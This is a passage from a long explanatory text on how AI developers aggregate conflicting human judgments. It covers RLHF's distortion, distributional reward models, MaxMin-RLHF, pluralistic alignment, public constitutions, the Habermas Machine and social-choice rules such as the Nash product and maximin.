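which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose one reply is worth 1 to 20% of users and nothing to the rest, while every other reply is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. The minority almost always chooses the special reply when it appears. The majority rejects it only 62% of the time, because it doesn't care much. These tendencies cancel out, and the special reply wins half of its comparisons, just like all the others. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other reply, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it.

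People's inconsistency is useful here. If everyone always chose the reply they valued more, comparisons wouldn't show how much more they valued it. In the 51–49 example with β at 5, suppose the 51% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. The 51% would choose A only 62% of the time and the 49% would almost never choose it, so A would win just 32% of comparisons with B. The stronger preference counts for more because people who barely prefer A often choose B. But this works only if everyone is equally inconsistent when the difference in value between two replies is the same, and the kidney studies found that some people are much less consistent than others. Pooled data can't distinguish annotators who are careless from those who have only a slight preference.

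Gölz and colleagues showed that without the penalty for drifting, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially as β increases. This can happen if annotators have mostly compared each of two replies with a third, and rarely compared the two with each other. The scores then reflect how each did against the third reply. If that reply is too far from the original model for the assistant to use, the assistant has to choose between the first two using scores that are a poor guide to which one people prefer.

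Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by replacing fitted scores with a search for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable 2.5. That doesn't make it better in every case or more favorable to minority views. If the annotators in the 51–49 example answer with perfect consistency, Nash learning always gives reply A.

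These are constructed worst cases, and nobody has measured the loss in a deployed assistant. Gölz and colleagues also leave open whether the exponential failure can occur when annotators compare replies written by the same model that the assistant must stay close to. The usual pipeline, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, works roughly like that.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. In one version, it gives each reply *a* a mean μ(*a*) and a standard deviation *s*(*a*). The predicted chance that annotators prefer *a* to *b* is

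Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(*s*(*a*)² + *s*(*b*)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve used for the Moral Machine's voters. A large standard deviation marks a reply that people judge very differently.

They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in one half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other. The reward model wasn't given the annotators' instructions. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the replies and how much from hidden context. The replies accounted for 89% when they trained on the helpfulness half alone, 77% on the harmlessness half and 53% on both together, so the method had detected the conflict without anyone labelling it.

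A developer can use the spread by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range, such as at the first percentile, which for a normal distribution is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then scores −2.5, while one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.3, so the less divisive reply ranks higher. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts (66% against 68%). The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time when the researchers used its average scores.

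The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, and it is unclear how well the method would work on people who disagree about assisted dying. The spread also doesn't separate disagreement from instability, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's momentary errors as hidden context too. Caution has a drawback on moral questions because it favours replies that hardly anyone dislikes, even if the people who dislike the alternative are prejudiced or careless. An assistant trained this way in a society divided over slavery would have learned to avoid condemning it.

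### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must serve a group badly if the group's preferences are distinctive, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. They demonstrated this by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. The table gives the share of each group's comparisons that a single reward model predicted correctly.

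| Majority to minority | Majority's choices | Minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the minority was one in three, the model learned nothing useful about the minority's choices, and when the minority was smaller, the model tended to favour the replies the minority rejected.

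The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the tests, this put every simulated user in the right group after four rounds. Then, at each small step of the assistant's training, the program finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the assistant to raise it. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

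Across three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the MaxMin assistant to the original model in 56% to 60% of comparisons, with GPT-4 again judging in place of people. For an assistant trained with a single reward on the 10:1 data, the figure was 45% to 46%. But the researchers seem to have trained MaxMin on equal numbers from both groups, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on an equal mix, which scored 52% to 54%. By that comparison, the other group also gained one or two points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could easily be chance, though all six were in the same direction.

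The method has the best chance of working when the groups' wishes are compatible, as they were in a smaller experiment. The majority wanted film reviews to be positive and the minority wanted them to be short. A single reward followed the majority and produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. By contrast, people who think assisted dying is always wrong and people who think it can be right cannot both get the verdict they want.

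Maximin also requires knowing which group is worst off, which comparisons can't establish. They determine only the differences between a group's scores, so shifting all of them by the same amount changes none of the model's predictions. Suppose group 1's scores for replies A and B are 3 and 1, and group 2's are 0 and 2. The lowest score is 0 under A and 1 under B, so maximin picks B. If we subtract 2 from both of group 1's scores, the lowest score is still 0 under A but drops to −1 under B, so maximin picks A, although neither group's preferences have changed. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the original model, but that treats the original model as a fair starting point.

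### Giving up on a single best reply

All these methods still look for one policy that suits everybody. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three other aims for a model whose users disagree. The model could present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to a specified viewpoint, or match the split of answers in a population.

Research on these aims is uneven. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both what the model should do and which group of real people it should be compared with. The review counted some of the 29 more than once because they tested several aims or groups.

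| Aim | General population | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of answers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen viewpoint | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Population's split | 3 | 10 | 5 |

### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. If asked about assisted dying, the assistant would explain that some people think the dying patient should decide, others think a doctor must never intentionally end a life, and others accept the practice in principle but fear that vulnerable patients could be pressured into it.

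This seems the best of the three for someone who wants to think the question through. It shows people the strongest considerations against their own view, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is right. It resembles reply B in the earlier example, so ordinary reward training might sometimes produce it by accident. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive replies, which would push training away from replies like this.

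One objection is that somebody still has to decide what is reasonable. With a threshold of 10% support, a view held by 9% of people is excluded, while a cruel view held by 30% is included unless the developer removes it. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to impose such restrictions, but this gives them back some of the power that the method was meant to avoid giving them. They also warn of false balance. Arguments about assisted dying rely partly on factual claims, such as how often patients change their minds, and an assistant that treats every claim as one of several reasonable opinions would mislead people about the evidence. Stating how much support each answer has might help, though Sorensen and colleagues cite other research suggesting that models at the time struggled to do this.

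Counting viewpoints is not enough to test this aim because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, a model can produce varied answers that no actual group holds and omit ones that many people hold. Their table shows that hardly anyone has checked models' answers against real people, and that no eligible study has done so for a particular country or subgroup. Methods are developing faster than these tests. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collected replies from models of different communities and had another model summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

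### Adapting to a chosen viewpoint

With steerable pluralism, the user or the organisation running the assistant specifies a perspective and the model answers from it. A hospice chaplain might ask how Catholic moral teaching applies to a patient who wants to die, and the reply should follow from that teaching even if most annotators reject it. Someone else could ask for an answer that puts the patient's choice first. This helps people whose values differ from the majority's and makes the assumptions behind a reply visible.

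The model may caricature the group it is asked to speak for. Catholics disagree with one another about medical care at the end of life, and a reply in the voice of "a Catholic" may hide those differences. Demographic details barely helped to predict new annotators' labels, so an assistant that used such details to guess a user's moral views would often be wrong. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model may change its answers when a group is named and still exaggerate how much that group differs from others.

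A correct answer doesn't prove that the model has adopted the viewpoint either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined models that were supposed to follow different organisations' decision policies. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though some models' reasoning matched the policy much better than others'. Such models could give different answers in a new case, as could annotators who agree on a verdict for different reasons.

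Developers also have to decide which viewpoints to permit, which again raises the problem of the reasonable range. A user's choice of viewpoint is a poor guide when the decision affects others. For example, a son who asks whether to support his mother's request to die can choose an assistant that shares his values, but she might not share them.

### Matching the population's split

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a specified population does. If 51% of that population think that assisted dying can be right and 49% think it is always wrong, the model answers "it can be right" 51% of the time and "it is always wrong" 49% of the time. Social scientists want this when they use a model to try out survey questions before asking people. It requires more than soft labels do, because the model's own replies have to vary in the same proportions.

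Giving each answer as often as people hold it is hard to defend as a way of giving advice. Two patients in the same situation could ask the same question and get opposite verdicts by chance, and neither would learn that people disagree. Harmful opinions would also appear as often as people hold them, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant used around the world also has no obvious population to match. If a model has learned how opinion divides on a question, it would usually do better to tell the user about the division.

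Ordinary training appears to move models away from this aim. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several language models before and after training to be better assistants. Nearly all gave answers further from people's afterwards. On a survey of global opinions, the distance between Americans' answers and those of one version of Google's Gemma rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. These models are old, but the suggested cause still applies, since training that rewards high scores does nothing to preserve the original proportions.

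Further training can restore some of the match. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on how people's answers split on about 1,000 survey questions about political and social topics. On questions the model hadn't seen, its average distance from the real splits was 0.13, down from 0.22 before this training. This distance is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. But whether the improvement carried over to a new topic depended on how closely the topics were related, so a model trained on opinions about taxes may not accurately predict how people split on assisted dying.

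Open-ended answers, which are closer to what chat assistants produce, were harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer in their own words. The distance on unseen questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model lost some of its ability to write creatively. The model had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

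A model can match a whole population's answers exactly and still be seriously wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reverses the groups correctly predicts that half of the whole population will choose A, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. If the groups were doctors and disabled patients, a hospital relying on the model would badly misjudge what each group wanted.

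Sorensen and colleagues don't expect one model to meet all three aims at once, because a reply that always covers both sides can't also vary with the population's split. An assistant could still meet them separately, by setting out the range of views when someone asks what to think about assisted dying, arguing from a viewpoint when someone asks for that, and reporting the split when someone asks what other people believe. But this is possible only because the person asking makes the decision, and a system that has to approve or refuse something itself can't just present both answers.

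## Writing an assistant's rules from public input

Developers of an assistant that has to approve or refuse requests itself could predict how people would vote on each request, as the Moral Machine's voting system did with car crashes. They could instead ask people in advance which rules the assistant should follow. People who disagree about assisted dying may still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. Rules are also easier to inspect than thousands of labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

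### A constitution by vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, then trained a model on the most widely supported rules. They believe it was the first language model to learn from rules collected from the public in this way.

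Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers began with 21 statements of their own, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", to show what a usable rule looked like. Participants generally had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

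The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything this kind of training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. They kept the ones with the broadest support, merged those that expressed the same idea, and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Developers call the finished list a constitution. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of replies using the list's principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices instead of those of human annotators. Huang and colleagues used the constitution to make replies less harmful and ordinary human comparisons to make them helpful.

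### Multiplying agreement across groups

If the researchers had simply counted votes, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every rule. They used a score called group-aware consensus instead. A program sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and then multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

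The program found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The table shows how the score works if the first group is exactly twice as large.

| Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 67% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.72 |
| 99% | 73% | 90% | 0.72 |

The first statement has more supporters than the second but only half its score, because most of the small group doesn't support it. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

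Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, which required roughly 85% support in both groups, or at least 72% in one if the other was unanimous. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern. That is partly right, but a bare majority could not have added a statement. The high threshold's more important effect is to exclude both rules when the two groups want opposite ones. The model's behaviour on that question then depends on the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

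The score also protects only the groups that the program finds. Suppose disabled people make up 5% of each group and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily gets in.

The number of groups can change which statement wins. A statement with 90% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.54 and loses to one with 70% and 80%, which scores 0.56. If the program splits the first group into two halves with identical views, the scores become 0.49 and 0.39, so the first statement wins even though nobody has changed a vote.

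Chance probably affected some of the results too. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements received at most about 140, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. A score near the threshold would then have a margin of error of about 0.1, and the median statement scored 0.70. Huang and colleagues set the threshold to keep the public's top 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they acknowledge that there was no "true" place to stop.

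### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Anthropic's constitution had a slight advantage on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

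On political questions, answers from the public's model were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so the model may have followed their rules better even though it matched their answers less closely. Delphi's training could not have produced this result, because it gave people no way to say they would rather not have a verdict.

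None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. When asked if the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The first response fits a constitution that emphasizes objectivity, but the researchers had chosen prompts to bring out differences between the models. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

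### Asking about replies instead of rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gathered views on this behaviour from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who did not read the Model Spec itself. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec.

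The participants agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying it had already learned from data about human preferences, so the model's rankings of many replies might have matched participants' views without the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the replies again without it would show how much of the agreement came from the Model Spec.

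OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into amendments. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked the changes against people's explanations. The researcher noticed participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher could read every response if many more people took part.

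OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording of one amendment, on political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of politician, party or topic. Both prohibit exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them, so the amendment clarified the rule more than it changed it.

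OpenAI did not adopt two larger proposals. Many participants wanted the assistant to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it already intended to allow this, but postponed it to do more work on safeguards first.

The reason for refusing tailored political content is sound. Participants judged one reply at a time, and someone can approve of a single tailored message without wanting a campaign to send ten million of them. OpenAI could have asked participants about use at that scale, but its staff considered it in an internal review instead. The company did not check the final proposals with the people whose answers had prompted them.

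### Discussion before the vote

Polis and OpenAI's survey recorded judgments that people made on their own. Another approach is to let people respond to each other's arguments before anyone counts their views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system for this, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The team tested it on British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but a developer could use the same procedure for an assistant's rules.

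1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election selects the best.
3. The members rank the selected statements themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
4. The system writes new statements using the criticisms. The members rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

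The elections use a voting rule that prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote. Such a rule would also have stopped the badly written copy of reply B from changing the winner in the assisted-dying example.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. This test also left out the round of criticism. Outside judges rated the system's statements clearer and more informative, but there was no significant difference in their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised people's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

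Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions from a version of the system that wasn't given the criticisms, so they weren't simply favouring the latest version.

### Did people's views move closer together?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side. In a group of five, a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the system. This is equivalent to one person switching from the minority to the majority in every five discussions, since each switch adds 40 points. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

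The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members, and an analysis of the texts found that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own views moved more often towards the majority, however. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the divided discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

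The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The share who thought the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

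A government would have found a minority in favour before the asylum discussion and a slim majority afterwards. One advantage of the later judgments is that people had considered other views. However, the assembly heard no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. Participants gave their new ratings immediately, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted. Many people in the trolley survey changed their ratings within about a week without any organised discussion.

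Bias in the system could also have had a modest effect on how the groups shifted. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between statements that leaned towards one side and groups that moved that way, and concluded that such bias didn't cause the shifts. But the estimated link was positive and imprecise (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07).

Some critics doubt that the purpose of deliberation is to agree on a text. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who submit comments privately miss the chance to build relationships. Evidence on the alternatives is limited, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well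 language models support deliberation.

### What the organisers decided

All three projects gave participants an equal say within limits that the organisers set, including limits on who could take part. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but their survey company couldn't match it by race. They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in a pilot had struggled with the task. This made the statements more usable but left out people whom such systems may affect even if they never use one. OpenAI's sample was international, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States and all of them had to read English.

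Organisers also decided what people could discuss. Tessler and colleagues generated questions with a language model and screened out those likely to provoke offensive comments. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies, so a participant who disliked all four replies could only rank them and explain why. Polis let people raise their own issues, but the moderators could remove them. They deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. The school's assistant, which found messages about bullying, might well be able to send an email, so its developers would need to know what people thought of that rule.

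Public input still has value despite these decisions. Someone has to remove the nonsense, and Huang and colleagues listed their decisions and published their data so that others could try different ones. But a company that presents its rules as the public's choice should say which proposals it rejected and why. It also matters whether the company can overrule the public. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but in the 2025 project the company kept the final say and warned that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority.

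### From a principle to a hard case

Broad principles attract agreement partly because they leave difficult questions open. Hardly anyone would vote against the principle that an assistant should be respectful. But if a manager tells the assistant that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued, one person may think respect for women requires it to condemn the plan, while another may think it should refuse without lecturing the manager. Both could have voted for the principle, so nobody could tell from its high consensus score which reply they wanted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is the reverse of the toll-booth driver case, where annotators agreed on the verdict but not on the reason.

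The manager's request comes from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's survey. *CoVal* published the criteria that the survey's participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. They rated criteria from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this). For the manager's request, "state a clear moral objection" and "maintain a neutral, non-judgmental tone" both had positive average ratings.

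The researchers released a full set of criteria, averaging 15 per prompt, and a core set of at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For the manager, the core criteria include warning about legal penalties and challenging sexist stereotypes. They leave out both the moral objection and the neutral tone, so the shorter list is easier to follow but doesn't settle how judgmental the assistant should be. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core set often reflects their participants' dominant views.

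They tested both sets with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The full set ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core set ordered 76% the same way. Dropping the conflicting criteria therefore did not reduce agreement with the combined ranking, but minority views have the least influence in a combined ranking.

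Using the full set also requires weighing people against each other. Its scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10 points. A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average contributes 12, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Sixteen people with a fairly strong view therefore count for only slightly more than one person with a very strong view. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim this is the best formula, and they published the data partly so others could try alternatives.

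Specific rules leave less room for interpretation. *C3AI* cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made assistants relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. But people are more likely to disagree about specific rules, and because there are more of them, the rules are more likely to conflict with each other. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to handle trade-offs between them. If two principles favour different replies and the training program uses each equally often, the result is much like training on two annotators who disagree.

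The Habermas Machine's statements can leave the same gap. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A group could unanimously accept a statement that some members want the school's assistant to report bullying while others fear false accusations, but that statement wouldn't determine whether the assistant should send the email.

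Showing people a rule's consequences before they approve it would help. Huang and colleagues suggest giving participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases. For the school, organisers could draft a rule on reporting, show people how the assistant would handle clear evidence, an ambiguous joke and a malicious accusation, then let them revise the rule. If people accepted the rule but rejected how the assistant handled the joke, the organisers would find the disagreement before the assistant sent a report.

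## Rules for deciding policy from conflicting judgments

Even organisers who collect people's judgments carefully need a procedure for turning those judgments into one decision. Economists call this an aggregation rule, and different rules can produce different policies from the same judgments.

Suppose the school has to decide what its AI assistant should do with messages that suggest bullying. Everyone scores four possible policies from 0 to 10. A 55% majority wants the assistant to report bullying quickly. The other 45% worry more about surveillance and false accusations.

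| Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Weighted sum | Nash product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report every worrying message | 10 | 0 | 5.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B: report only serious messages | 9 | 2 | **5.85** | 4.57 | 2 |
| C: let a complaints officer decide | 7 | 4 | 5.65 | **5.44** | 4 |
| D: report nothing, but explain how to complain | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5** |

Majority rule picks A, which beats each of the others by 55% to 45%. The weighted sum multiplies each group's score by its share of the people and adds the results, so B wins with 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.85. The weighted geometric mean, or Nash product, raises each score to the power of the group's share and multiplies the results, so C wins with 7^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 5.44. Maximin picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, which is D. The school could also adopt the favourite of one person drawn at random,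 which gives A 55% of the time and D 45% of the time.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, explain that the sum, the Nash product and maximin belong to one family, and differ only in how much they dislike inequality. With two groups, a standard way to write the family is to choose the policy with the highest value of

(*w*₁*u*₁^(1−α) + *w*₂*u*₂^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

where *w* is a group's share of the people, *u* is its score, and α measures the aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum. The choice matches the Nash product's as α approaches 1, and maximin's when α is very large. In the school's case, B wins if α is below about 0.2, C wins from there up to about 3.2, and D wins above that. A never wins, so the policy that a majority prefers is the only one that this whole family rejects.

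### What the scores have to mean

The smaller group gave no policy more than 5. Its members may dislike all four policies. They may instead be cautious scorers whose 5 means what other people's 10 means, in which case the school should double their scores. Or they may have started from too low a baseline, in which case the school should add 5 to each of their scores. Neither change affects how anyone ranks the policies, but each can change which policy wins.

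| Rule | Original scores | Smaller group's scores doubled | 5 added to smaller group's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A | A | A |
| Weighted sum | B | C | B |
| Nash product | C | C | B |
| Maximin | D | C | B and C tie |

Majority rule and the random ballot use only people's rankings, so they don't require comparing one person's scores with another's. But this also means they can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

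Summing the scores compares gains and losses, so a point must mean the same amount to everyone, but each person's scale can start at a different place. Maximin compares levels, so a given score must mean the same level for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out both requirements and explains that each is hard to justify if the scores measure private feelings.

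The Nash product doesn't need a common unit, because doubling the smaller group's scores multiplies every policy's result by 2^0.45, or 1.37, and leaves the order unchanged. But it does need a meaningful zero, which in bargaining theory is usually what each side gets if they fail to agree. Here, zero might mean having no assistant. A score of zero from even a very small group reduces a policy's result to zero. If the smaller group were only 1% of people and scored A at 1, A would win with 9.77, but if it scored A at 0, A would come last.

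One common remedy is to rescale everyone's scores so that their worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 10. B then wins under both the sum and the Nash product, and ties with C under maximin. But rescaling treats everyone's favourite as equally valuable to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would count a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone with expensive tastes who has just been given caviar.

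Scores are also easy to exaggerate. If the smaller group claims to value D at 10 and everything else at 0, D wins the sum with 7.25. If the larger group responds by doing the same for A, A wins with 5.5, the same result as majority rule. If both groups exaggerate this way under the Nash product, every policy scores zero. These rules therefore work best when the scores come from something people can't easily misstate, such as waiting times, or when voters have little reason to mislead.

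### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer compromises that maximize the sum or those that maximize the Nash product. They asked American adults to imagine that a local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, cut the cost of a medical visit, or lengthen people's lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

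In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. For instance, one proposal would cut the average cost of a visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. Adding the benefits favours the unequal proposal by 203 to 153, but multiplying them favours the equal one by 132,651 to 10,201.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The best option under the sum rule covers the largest area in the bar chart, and the best option under the product rule has the largest volume in the three-dimensional chart. Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules favored different options and 132 to scenarios where they favored the same one.

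| What participants saw | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |

The option favoured under the product rule was the clear favourite in every condition. Support for it was highest with the area chart, which Moore and colleagues had designed to represent the sum, so the charts don't seem to have created the preference. The answers from people who saw only numbers are less informative, because just 42% of them chose the shared option when the two rules agreed, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

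These scenarios are a narrow test, however. With three equal groups and only those three values, the sum and the product can have different outright winners only when one proposal gives 101, 101 and 1 and another gives 51 to everyone. Maximin also picks the equal proposal. The answers therefore show that most participants would give up 50 points of total benefit to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing, but not that they judge proposals by the Nash product.

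Other tests support the product more specifically. When benefits could take any value from 1 to 101, participants again preferred the product's choices to the sum's. Where the rules disagreed, they also preferred the product's choices to those of maximin and to those of a sum with an inequality penalty of any size. Moore and colleagues don't suggest that people multiply in their heads, and they leave open how people reach these judgments.

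The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to look for a middle option. People might accept more inequality if asked to choose the "best policy", and wording affected even philosophers' choices about how to save lives. The participants also had nothing at stake. The groups were always the same size and every benefit was at least 1, so the experiments don't show what people would want for a 55/45 split, or whether they would let a small group veto a policy by scoring it 0.

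These two rules lead to the same decision in many cases. Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets and found that the rules disagreed in 0.7% of cases based on the Moral Machine and 1% of cases in another dataset. For a third dataset, which lists values for and against various actions, they report 15%, but their published counts (1,521 of 98,694) give 1.5%. They describe their figures as rough. A developer could run a similar check before debating which rule to use, and concentrate on the cases where the rules disagree.

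### How a consistent group can contradict itself

People can vote on the reasons for acting instead of scoring whole policies. Suppose the school agrees that the assistant should report a message only if (*p*) it shows bullying and (*q*) that kind of bullying is serious enough to report. Three people judge one message.

| | *p* | *q* | Both *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
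| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q*, and rejects the two together. Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts, where one majority of judges can find that a contract prohibited an action, another that the defendant did it, and a third that the defendant isn't liable.

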